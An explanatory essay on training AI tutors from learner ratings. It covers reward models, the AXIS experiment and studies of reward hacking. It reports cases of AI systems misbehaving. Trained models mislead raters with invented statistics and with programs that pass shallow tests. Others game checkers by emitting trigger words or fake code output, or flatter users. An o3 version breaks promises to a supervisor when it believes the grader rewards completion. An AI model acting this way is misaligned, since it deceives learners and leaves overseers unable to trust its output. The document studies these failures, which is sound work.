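# Whether learners' ratings can train an AI tutor to be correct

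## How a learner's rating becomes a reward for an AI tutor

An AI tutor is a program, usually a large language model with instructions for teaching, that explains a subject, answers a student's questions and comments on the student's work. Developers can train it on students' ratings. Students press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, pick the better of two explanations or score an explanation from 1 to 10, and training shifts the program towards answers that score well. These ratings cost almost nothing and can arrive in large numbers, while having experts check explanations one at a time is slow and expensive. But students usually don't know the subject yet, so it is an open question whether their ratings can push a tutor towards correct answers.

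In a hypothetical example, a survey records satisfaction as low, medium or high, and a first-term statistics student asks the tutor what type of variable this is. The right answer is ordinal, because the categories have an order. The tutor replies that the variable is nominal, meaning that its categories are only names. It gives a plausible reason, that the answers are words and nobody can do arithmetic with words. The reply is short, friendly and easy to follow. The student, who had no idea beforehand, accepts the tutor's answer and presses thumbs-up.

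Real AI tutors make mistakes in statistics. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, examined 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on a mock exam at the University of Munich in January 2024. About 7% contained errors, from small technical slips to misleading explanations of a concept, even though the platform had given the model the correct solutions. The platform also instructed the model to keep its language positive and motivating, so a wrong comment would have much the same tone as a right one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the 7% is weak evidence of how often current tutors err.

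### Four things a rating might track

The student's thumbs-up could reflect any of four things. Correctness is whether the content is true and its reasoning valid. Clarity is how easily the student can follow the explanation. Felt learning is how much the student believes they have learned. Learning gain is how much the student's test score improves from before the teaching to after it. The reply about the satisfaction survey scored well on clarity and felt learning, but it was false and would lose the student a mark in the exam.

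In *AXIS*, a system that collects explanations from learners and chooses among them by other learners' ratings, learners rated a clear but wrong explanation as more helpful than a vague one (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2016). The problem described a jar with five chocolate and three oatmeal cookies and asked for the probability of drawing a chocolate cookie and then an oatmeal one, which is 5/8 × 3/7 = 15/56. The wrong explanation argued for 3/7, leaving out the first draw, and averaged 5.2 out of 10 for helpfulness. The vague one never arrived at a number and averaged 4.2, while two correct explanations averaged 6.8 and 7.7. The ratings did favour correct explanations, but these learners had already seen the right answer when they rated.

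A correct answer can also be of little use. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) describes AI replies to programming students that were technically correct but marked "unhelpful", often because they used algorithms or libraries from outside the course. When a reply contains correct, runnable code, the student can also paste it in and learn little, having skipped the reasoning the exercise was meant to teach.

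A well-organised explanation does not guarantee learning. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that AI judges rated highly gave people no advantage over working alone, while short explanations written by experts helped those who had started out stronger. The judges were language models, so this is not evidence about what learners find clear. Learners can also misjudge how much they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), physics students randomly assigned to active classes learned more than those assigned to lectures, but believed they had learned less.

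### From ratings to training

The first step is to collect ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta, where chatbot users could attach a heart to any message. About 0.1% of messages got one. The hearts were concentrated in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, so the ratings a company receives this way may include few from conversations in which someone was trying to learn.

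Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings, because no crowd of people could rate every answer that training generates. For single reactions like hearts, the reward model estimates the probability that a message receives one. For preference ratings, where a person picks the better of two answers, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a score r and sets

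P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the formula comes from an older model in which each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, turns that fraction into the sigmoid of the difference in scores. Equal scores give each item an even chance of winning, a one-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

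The formula can describe a noisy or unreliable judge, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, but it has no term for correctness. If 73 students in 100 prefer the false "nominal" explanation to the "ordinal" one, the false explanation's fitted score will be about one point higher. Ratings from more students of the same kind would only make the estimate of that gap more certain.

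The last step is to train the tutor. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Companies normally combine several signals. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had started to flatter users. At Meta, a version with a heavy weight on predicted hearts received 28% more hearts in a live test. Pushing too hard on that signal also produced a model that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

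A flawed rating does more damage when optimisation pressure is higher, meaning that the process searches harder and more widely for answers that score well. The pressure in *AXIS* was light because the system only chose among 9 to 12 explanations per problem, all written by people. Reinforcement learning on a language model can search more widely and produce kinds of text that no learner has ever rated.

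### The true reward, the human rating and the learned proxy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the procedure above.) The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human rating is the judgment of a person with limited time and knowledge. The learned proxy is the reward model's prediction of that judgment, and it is the only one of the three that training directly increases.

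In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, raters mostly judged a program by running two or three simple tests on it, so the researchers used a proxy that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This proxy correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters correlated with one another (0.63). The true reward, which required passing every test, correlated with the ratings at only 0.49. The proxy therefore imitated the raters very well but was still a poor measure of whether the programs worked. More data and a bigger reward model can bring the proxy closer to the ratings, but they don't bring the ratings closer to the truth, which is the main concern when the raters are learners.

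Averaging many learners' ratings will remove some of the error in them. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) model a label as the true value plus errors from the item's difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. Errors from tiredness cancel out over many students, but the error from an item that misleads nearly all of them remains.

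The true reward depends on what we choose to count as success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, notes that if valid reasoning matters, a right answer reached through flawed steps should count as a failure. Valid reasoning plainly matters for a tutor, since the steps are most of what the student learns.

Some systems also ask for a confidence rating, and the wording of the question matters a lot. Wen and colleagues asked raters how sure they were that an output was correct, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and counted anything above 50% as approval. Williams and colleagues asked learners, before and after the explanation, how likely they were to solve a similar problem without help, from 1 (no chance) to 10 (certain). The first question has people judge the tutor's text, while the second has them judge their own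 ability. That second judgement is close to felt learning, and a test can check it the same afternoon. The statistics student could sincerely give the highest rating on both questions.

### When approval favours correct answers

Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if the learner approves it and 0 otherwise. Learners approve correct answers with probability a1 and wrong ones with probability a0, the false approval rate. The average reward is therefore a1 − a0 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

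Common training methods compare each answer's rating with the average rating of answers to the same question. Suppose learners approve of correct answers at rate a1 and wrong answers at rate a0, and a share q of the tutor's answers is correct. The average rating is then a0 + q(a1 − a0). Correct answers score (1 − q)(a1 − a0) above it on average, and wrong answers score q(a1 − a0) below it. For a given q, these gaps depend only on the difference between the two approval rates, so learners who approve of nearly everything can still be useful if they approve of correct answers somewhat more often.

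In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed what happens when a model trains on an unreliable checker. In their analysis, wrong answers die out if a1 − a0 is positive, drift in frequency if it is zero, and take over if it is negative. When they deliberately corrupted the test results for Python exercises, accuracy switched from rising to falling where the difference crossed zero. This suggests that if the difference is positive, a noisy checker slows learning but doesn't change the eventual outcome, which is encouraging for training on learner ratings.

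Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments that, with the difference fixed at 0.3, accuracy ended at 14.6 when most of the errors were wrong programs accepted and at 16.0 when most were right programs rejected. With clean rewards it ended at 20.8. This matters for learners because students who cannot check an answer presumably err mostly by accepting wrong ones.

The bigger qualification is that the derivation assumes approval depends only on correctness. With invented figures of a1 = 0.90 and a0 = 0.80, correctness raises the chance of approval by 0.10, and training should slowly improve the tutor. Suppose a confident tone also raises that chance by 0.15, up to a maximum of 1.

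| | Plain tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A confident wrong answer (0.95) now scores higher than a plain correct one (0.90), which happens whenever the bonus for tone is larger than a1 − a0. A tutor that always knows the answer can still get the highest score by giving it confidently. But a tutor that doesn't know gains more from sounding confident than from being correct in a plain tone, and tone is usually much easier to learn than knowledge. Once every answer sounds confident, being correct adds only 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05 to the score, half of what it added at the start.

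In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this by training small language models on long decimal sums with a checker that had the right answers but also approved any output containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a model that solved 85.6% of the sums after clean training levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", because it learned to open with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write something that looked like code and invent the output. A checker that approved near misses also stalled progress. Such a checker resembles a student who cannot tell an almost-right explanation from a right one. Moderate rates of random error in the checker only delayed learning.

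Those faults were planted, and they worked every time. A word that won approval only half the time did not take over, so a modest bonus for tone may turn out to be harmless in practice. Against that, a0 need not hold still while the tutor trains: Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before it. Whether real learners' approval behaves more like random noise or more like a planted word is something only measurements on learners can settle, and researchers and developers have meanwhile taken four positions on what to do with the ratings:

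1. Train on them, as Williams and colleagues did, because learners know best what helps them and their approval leans towards good explanations.
2. Distrust them, because a system that trains on the approval of people who cannot check its answers may get better at convincing them without getting better at the subject.
3. Divide the judgement, so that learners rate clarity while experts or answer keys decide correctness.
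4. Reward what students can do afterwards, as Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, did when they selected hints by how students performed on their next attempt and over the whole practice session.

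## The case for training on learner ratings

Many online maths exercises show students the right answer after they try, but don't explain why it is right. ASSISTments, an American homework platform, had hundreds of problems like this in 2016, and the designer who maintained them had asked undergraduates to write explanations, without much success. Williams and colleagues built *AXIS* for people in her position, and their reasons for using learners' ratings as the reward still make a good case for the approach.

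Learners know what confuses them because they have just run into it, while someone who has taught probability for years may have forgotten why it was hard. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call learners experts in typical misconceptions. *RiPPLE* (2019), which describes a platform where students write and judge practice material for one another, makes the same argument for having students write the material.

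A rating is also tied directly to the explanation, because the learner reads one text and scores it seconds later. Whether she solves the next problem depends not only on the explanation but also on what she already knew, how hard the problem is and whether she misreads it. Williams and colleagues wanted explanations that help people solve the next problem, but they judged that result too noisy to use as the reward. The result also has only two values, right or wrong, while a rating has ten steps.

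An experiment could need fewer students if it compared ratings instead of answers to the next problem. To take invented figures, suppose a better explanation raises the chance of solving the next problem from 60% to 70%. An experiment would need about 350 students per explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the better explanation also earns one more point out of ten, and ratings typically vary by 2.5 points, about 100 students per explanation would be enough to detect the difference in ratings with the same probability. A single course might have 100 students for each explanation, but would rarely have 350.

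Finally, learners with only partial knowledge can still give useful ratings. A student who could not have solved the problem may notice that a number is unexplained or that a step is missing. The earlier derivation requires only that learners approve of correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. In *AXIS*, moreover, nearly half of the learners got at least three quarters of the problems right on their own.

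### The AXIS experiment

The researchers chose four algebra and probability problems for which the ASSISTments designer had already written explanations, to use for comparison. They paid 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to solve the problems. Each person entered an answer, saw the correct one, and then read an explanation by an earlier learner and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10. *AXIS* also prompted people to explain the answer in their own words. The first few people had no earlier explanations to rate, so they could only write their own.

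Learners wrote between 60 and 72 explanations for each problem. *AXIS* checked each explanation before showing it to anyone else. It had to be longer than 60 characters, and its writer had to claim above-average knowledge of such problems and rate its chance of helping another learner above 6 out of 10. Only 9 to 12 per problem passed.

Choosing which explanation to show is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he has hardly tried. In *AXIS*, each explanation corresponds to a machine and the learner's rating corresponds to the payout.

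The researchers used Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over how good each explanation might be. When a learner arrives, it draws one random value from each distribution and shows the explanation with the highest value. That is usually an explanation with high ratings, but one with few ratings has a wide distribution and sometimes has the highest value, so it still gets tried. *Crowdsourcing and Education*, by Doroudi, Williams and colleagues, describes how an even split between two explanations might shift to 60/40 and then to 80/20 as ratings come in.

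*AXIS* used Beta distributions. Beta(s, f) works like a record of s successes and f failures, and its mean is s / (s + f). A rating of r out of 10 added r successes and 10 − r failures. Every new explanation started at Beta(19, 1), as if two people had already rated it 9 and 10, which gave it an expected rating of 9.5. If the first two real learners both rate it 5, the update is

Beta(19 + 5 + 5, 1 + 5 + 5) = Beta(29, 11), with mean 29/40 = 0.725, or 7.25 out of 10.

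The high starting estimate ensures that new explanations get tried, and two lukewarm ratings are enough to remove most of the advantage. After ten ratings of 5, the expected rating would be 69/120, or 5.75 out of 10. Oddly, the update treats one person's rating as ten independent trials, which implies that ratings of the same explanation differ by only about 1.5 points. If learners disagree more than that, the algorithm's estimates narrow too quickly.

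To find out whether the chosen explanations taught anything, Williams and colleagues recruited 524 new people. For each problem, they randomly assigned people to see the answer alone, an explanation from the *AXIS* pool, an explanation that the filter had discarded, or the designer's own explanation. People then attempted twelve test problems without feedback. For each original problem, one test problem had the same structure with new numbers, and two required the same idea in an unfamiliar form. Williams and colleagues weighted each pool explanation's results by how often the bandit would have shown it after its first 150 learners.

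Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points from the first problems to the test for people who had *AXIS* explanations, compared with 2.7 points for people who saw only answers and 2 points for those who saw discarded explanations. On unfamiliar problems, the advantage was 9 to 12 points. Learners also rated the *AXIS* explanations as more helpful than the discarded ones (6.83 against 6.03). Confidence in solving such a problem without help rose by 0.71 on a ten-point scale for people who had *AXIS* explanations and did not change for those who saw only answers. Higher ratings therefore went with greater confidence and larger learning gains, as supporters of learner ratings would hope.

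Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between the *AXIS* explanations and the designer's. That is impressive for explanations written by untrained people, but it doesn't show that the two sets were equally good. When the researchers report a standard error for a comparison of accuracy, it is about 3 to 4 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a five-point gap.

### How much of the gain came from the ratings

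The comparison of 12 points with 2 mostly doesn't measure the effect of selecting by ratings, because the filter removed the discarded explanations before any other learner could rate them. The filter's conditions could account for much of the difference, since people who say they know the topic are probably right more often, and a longer text is more likely to contain the whole argument. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require comparing the pool weighted by the bandit with the same pool shown at random. The researchers randomised every explanation in the pool, so they had the data for this comparison, but they report no such test.

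The filter does give a different reason to trust learners' judgement. It relied on learners to judge their own knowledge and writing, without an expert, and their judgement seems to have had some value. But they were judging text they had written, whereas the case for training on ratings depends on how well they judge text they read.

The 150 learners may also have been too few to rank the explanations within a pool. *Adaptive Experiments Under Data Sparse Settings* (Song, Musabirov and colleagues, 2025), which Williams co-wrote, simulated 239 students, the size of a real statistics course, each rating one of ten explanations as helpful or unhelpful. When the chance of a "helpful" rating varied across explanations by up to 10 percentage points, a statistical test after Thompson sampling confirmed the best one in 3.7% of runs. When it varied by up to 30 points, the figure was 43.6%. *AXIS*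 used ratings out of ten, which carry more information than a yes or no, but it had fewer learners.

Even with a thousand students, ratings improve less than one might expect. In another of these simulations, nine explanations each had a 50% chance of a "helpful" rating and the tenth had a 60% chance. On average, 51.0% of ratings were "helpful" under random assignment, 53.5% under Thompson sampling, and 55.3% under a variant that relies more on early ratings. But the variant can permanently drop the best explanation if its first ratings happen to be poor. Thompson sampling has a milder version of this problem. It shows explanations with a few poor early ratings to far fewer students, so it may never adequately test one that would have helped students with a particular misconception.

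The learners had already seen the right answer, so the experiment tested ratings together with an answer key. Developers can do the same for textbook exercises by showing learners the answer first, but not when a student asks a question that has no prepared answer.

Because the bandit only chose among existing explanations, the worst it could do was favor a pleasant but weak one. The result should therefore apply quite well to a tutor that picks from a stock of human-written explanations, but much less well to a language model whose training keeps changing what it writes.

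Williams and colleagues acknowledged some of this, noting that people often overestimate how well they understand something, that the study's participants were paid crowd workers, and that later versions could use quiz results as the reward.

### Student ratings in courses

Universities have collected student-made material on a much larger scale. On PeerWise, students write questions with explanations, and classmates answer and rate them. According to *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023), students at 3,000 institutions had published about 7 million questions there.

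Much of this material is good. *Assessing the quality of a student-generated question repository* (2013) reports grades for a sample of explanations from a university physics course over two years. More than 95% of the questions came with an explanation, although PeerWise did not require one, and about two thirds of the sample earned "good" or "excellent". These grades measure how well students write, but they don't show whether classmates' ratings would have picked out the good two thirds.

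The RiPPLE platform relies on student judgement more directly. Instructors can have competent students moderate new material, much as academics review papers, or let students flag anything inappropriate. *RiPPLE* cites 2019 work by Whitehill, Aguerrebere and Hylak as evidence that non-experts may be able to judge a learning resource accurately, and that an algorithm which estimates each person's reliability makes the result more accurate. This is encouraging, but the quality of a resource is broader than its correctness. A tutor's developer has to worry about a well-made worked example that could score highly on quality despite one wrong step.

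### Language models trained on ordinary users' feedback

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on the reactions of ordinary users. Most of these users were not taking a course, but like students, they were reacting to answers they had not written. Some groups measured accuracy as well as popularity.

The most favourable result comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*. They took a large public collection of chatbot conversations and used a language model to classify each user's next message by how satisfied it sounded. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After filtering, they trained a reward model on 186,000 labelled reactions. It scored 65.6% on a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer factually correct answers, and all eight conventional reward models in the comparison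 scored lower. With the amount of data held constant, reactions from more users produced a better reward model.

They then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Llama wrote eight responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and training made Llama more likely to give responses like the best one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. Scores on two tests used to estimate human preference rose by about 8 points each.

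Training on ordinary people's reactions can therefore go along with better maths, but it is less clear that the improvement came from the reactions. The reward model was built from Qwen3, which is already good at mathematics, so its ability to recognise correct answers may have come from Qwen3's earlier training. A conventional reward model also raised the same Llama model's score on GSM8K to 86.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on these users. Retraining the reward model on shuffled reactions would show how much their content contributed.

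Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They show the model what the user wrote next and compute how likely each word of the original answer would have been if the model had known this in advance. Each word y_i gets the score

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y_<i is the answer up to that word. Training makes words with negative scores less likely. In their example a user demands a yes or no, receives a whole sentence and complains, and the superfluous words lose probability.

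After training on 14,000 real conversations, four small models mostly got better at following instructions, but their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, barely changed. This is expected, because the user's message is the only new information in the method. If the statistics student from the earlier example replies "thanks, that makes sense", the message gives the model no reason to doubt that the survey variable is nominal.

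Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, come closest to testing the argument from partial knowledge. They found no open dataset of people working through hard reasoning problems with a model, so they simulated one from 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, in which human annotators had already marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the faulty step without correcting it, and the model rewrote its solution. They then trained the model to favour the rewrite over the original. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose by about 5 points.

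A model seems able to learn from people who can say where an explanation goes wrong, even if they don't know how to fix it. But these simulated users complained only about real errors, because the annotators had found the errors for them.

| Training | Feedback | Accuracy test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Real users' reactions | GSM8K | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| | | MATH-500 (harder maths) | 49.6 | 51.6 |
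| | | MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Real users' next messages | MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Real users' next messages | MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| Jin and colleagues | Simulated users with verified errors | Four reasoning benchmarks | 26.5 | 31.8 |

Other results are less favourable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on users' feedback improved scores on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder benchmark. When Han and colleagues at Meta trained on heart reactions, a separate helpfulness score, modelled on trained annotators' preferences, fell by 4% with a small weight on hearts and by 16% with a large one. Hearts mostly rewarded a cheerful tone, whereas the reactions Peng and colleagues collected were mostly complaints, which are more likely to concern the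 content.

Some of the disappointing results may come from using language models as judges, which can underrate what users contribute. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared revisions that a model wrote with and without the user's feedback, partly on constructed cases where they knew the right outcome. The revisions with feedback fixed the user's problem more often, but language models acting as judges often preferred the version that had not fixed it. Tests with fixed answers, like those in the table, don't have this problem.

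### Whether the user can see the outcome

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, directly tested how much training on user approval depends on what the user can see. Small language models did tasks for simulated users by day, and each night they trained on the attempts that a second model judged the users to have approved. In an online shopping task, the users knew whether the model had bought the right product. Four of five runs rose from around 13 points out of 100 to between 53 and 60 in two weeks, close to the 63 that models reached by training on the true outcomes. The fifth run collapsed after the first night, when it trained on a failed attempt for which one user had politely thanked it. By day 60 the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although the attempts they trained on were still mostly correct, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

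In a customer-service simulation, the customers could not see the database that recorded whether their requests had gone through. They thanked the model sincerely, but 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. In a month, the larger of the two models went from solving 23% of test tasks to solving 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the customers' inability to see the database may not explain the whole decline.

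Kongsilp also compared approval with success before any training, which gives the two approval rates from the earlier derivation. In retail tasks, customers clearly approved after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, a difference of +0.44. In airline tasks, they approved after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, a difference of −0.24, so rewarding approval there would favour failure. A student with the answer key is in much the same position as the retail customer, while one with only the tutor's word is closer to the airline customer. The rates are rough because they rest on 34 approvals in 292 conversations.

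## The case that learner ratings train persuasion

Kongsilp's airline customers favoured failures even before any training. People who distrust learner ratings expect training to make approval less reliable still. Their argument has three premises:

1. Raters miss some errors.
2. Some features of an answer, such as a confident tone or an impressive quotation, raise approval without making the answer more correct.
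3. Training finds these features and produces more of them.

If the premises hold, learners' approval of a tutor can rise while its correctness stays the same. Approval can also rise because the tutor gets more answers right.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested the argument on two tasks with known right answers. In the story task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that earlier readers had voted for most. In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs for difficult problems, each with about 34 tests. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

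Thirty-five people from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, judged the arguments. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the researchers had already dismissed applicants who tended to agree blindly with the model. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned extra pay for correct verdicts.

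The researchers tried two reward models for the story task. The task-specific one was trained to imitate earlier human verdicts on answers with arguments. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' replies. For the programming task, the reward was the two-test check described earlier.

After training, the raters approved more of the output in all three settings, while correctness barely improved.

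| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts both wrong answers that raters approved and correct answers that they rejected. The false approval rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise can't be explained by the model failing on different questions. Between 71% and 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the change was not due to a few gullible raters.

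The figures from before training already support the premise that raters miss errors. Experienced readers accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, and experienced programmers accepted 30% of the wrong programs.

Noisy ratings can improve a tutor only if the difference between the two approval rates, a1 − a0, is positive. If about half of the answers in the story task were right, as expected from a model that mostly guesses between two options, this difference equals 1 minus twice the error rate. On that assumption, it fell from about +0.18 to +0.04 with the general reward, and from about +0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one. In the second case, a developer who collected fresh ratings and trained again would reward wrong answers more often than right ones.

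Most of the features that won approval were ones a student would like. Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were often incoherent, and some switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments stayed consistent and cited invented statistics or selected passages from the story. One rater approved a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

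The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program the model wrote before training passed 58% of the official tests, but it had a clear structure and a rater quickly spotted the missing condition. The program it wrote after training passed 33% of the official tests, but it passed all three of the rater's tests, and the rater approved it.

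Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and false approval grew much less than before. In the story task, this training had not improved the explanations, and raters often said they were unsure. A developer comparing the two kinds of training by approval alone would therefore have chosen the misleading model.

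### What the model and its judge could see

Part of this result came from missing information. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found from the code that the model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training, which in 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to work out the answer. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

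Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

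They did not repeat the human judgements or the task-specific reward. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problem descriptions, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there. The programming result is therefore the most solid of the three.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with little time cannot check a long text for every answer. They defended the cuts to the model's own input as common in training software.

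The original setup is hard to defend as a description of ordinary RLHF, since a company that wants a model to answer questions about stories would let the model read them. But a judge who hasn't seen the story is quite realistic for learner ratings. Like that judge, the statistics student who reads that the satisfaction survey is nominal has nothing to check the claim against.

But an AI tutor is usually in a better position than Wen's story model because it can often work out the correct answer, and a true explanation may well be the easiest one to make convincing. In the original story task, the judge could not check the answer and the model mostly had no way to work it out. Neither team tested a model that can work out the answer with a judge that cannot check it, which is the usual situation in tutoring. The danger is probably greatest on questions where the tutor is uncertain.

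### Hurried raters and small models

A careful student given more than three minutes might not do better. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes.

Working with a chatbot through a whole task doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students new to machine learning repaired two faulty programs, one with help from a chatbot designed to endorse their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The students could run their code and see how well it performed.

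The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions. They relied too much on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The study was small and did not train a chatbot on the ratings. Equal ratings would not train a tutor to agree with mistakes, but they also would not prevent it from learning to do so for some other reason.

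The models in Wen's experiment were also tiny by current standards. A larger model knows more right answers, which should help, but it may also be better at working out what earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this second effect in a much more capable model, OpenAI's o3. The study used versions saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

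Following its developers' intentions and pursuing a high score usually lead a model to behave the same way, so the researchers had to separate the two motives. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

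The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 programming evaluations, the late version also followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless coding style choices more than the early version did. When the invented documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over training.

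This is good evidence that further reinforcement learning can make a capable model more responsive to what it predicts its grader will reward. It is less direct evidence about tutors, because the grader was automated, the tasks involved programming, and the model lacked the safety training a released model would have had. If a tutor trained on learner ratings showed the same tendency, it could reason about what students approve of and would not need to find persuasive features by trial and error.

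### A rater who sees only part of what happened

More ratings do not necessarily help. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns, even from unlimited comparisons, if the rater sees only part of what happened. In their model, s stands for everything that happened and G(s) for its true value. The rater sees only an observation o, forms a belief B(s | o) about what lies behind it, and rates according to the average value under that belief:

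G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over every s′ that the rater considers possible.

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true value and trains the system to maximise it.

For example, suppose a student asks a question that the tutor doesn't know the answer to. The tutor can present a guess as a confident explanation, or it can honestly say which step it is unsure of and point to the textbook. Suppose a correct explanation is worth 10 to the student, a wrong one −10, and the honest reply 2. If the guess is right half the time, it is worth 0 on average, so the honest reply is better.

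The student, however, cannot tell a right explanation from a wrong one. From experience with easier questions, she believes that 90% of the tutor's confident explanations are right, so to her the guess looks worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

The learner rates the guess above the honest reply, so training teaches the tutor to guess. She would rate the honest reply higher only if she believed that fewer than 60% of the tutor's confident explanations were right.

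Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system meets the definition, whether or not it intends to deceive, when it looks better to the rater than a reference system does and the rater overestimates it by more on average. Here, the student overestimates a wrong guess by 18 points. The guess is wrong half the time, so the average overestimate is 9 points, compared with 0 for the honest reply.

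Too little trust causes a different problem. Suppose a short, correct explanation is worth 10, but a suspicious student thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right and so values it at 0. A long version that justifies every step would remove her doubts but use up practice time, so it is worth only 6. She rates the long version higher. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the system gives up real value to make a better impression.

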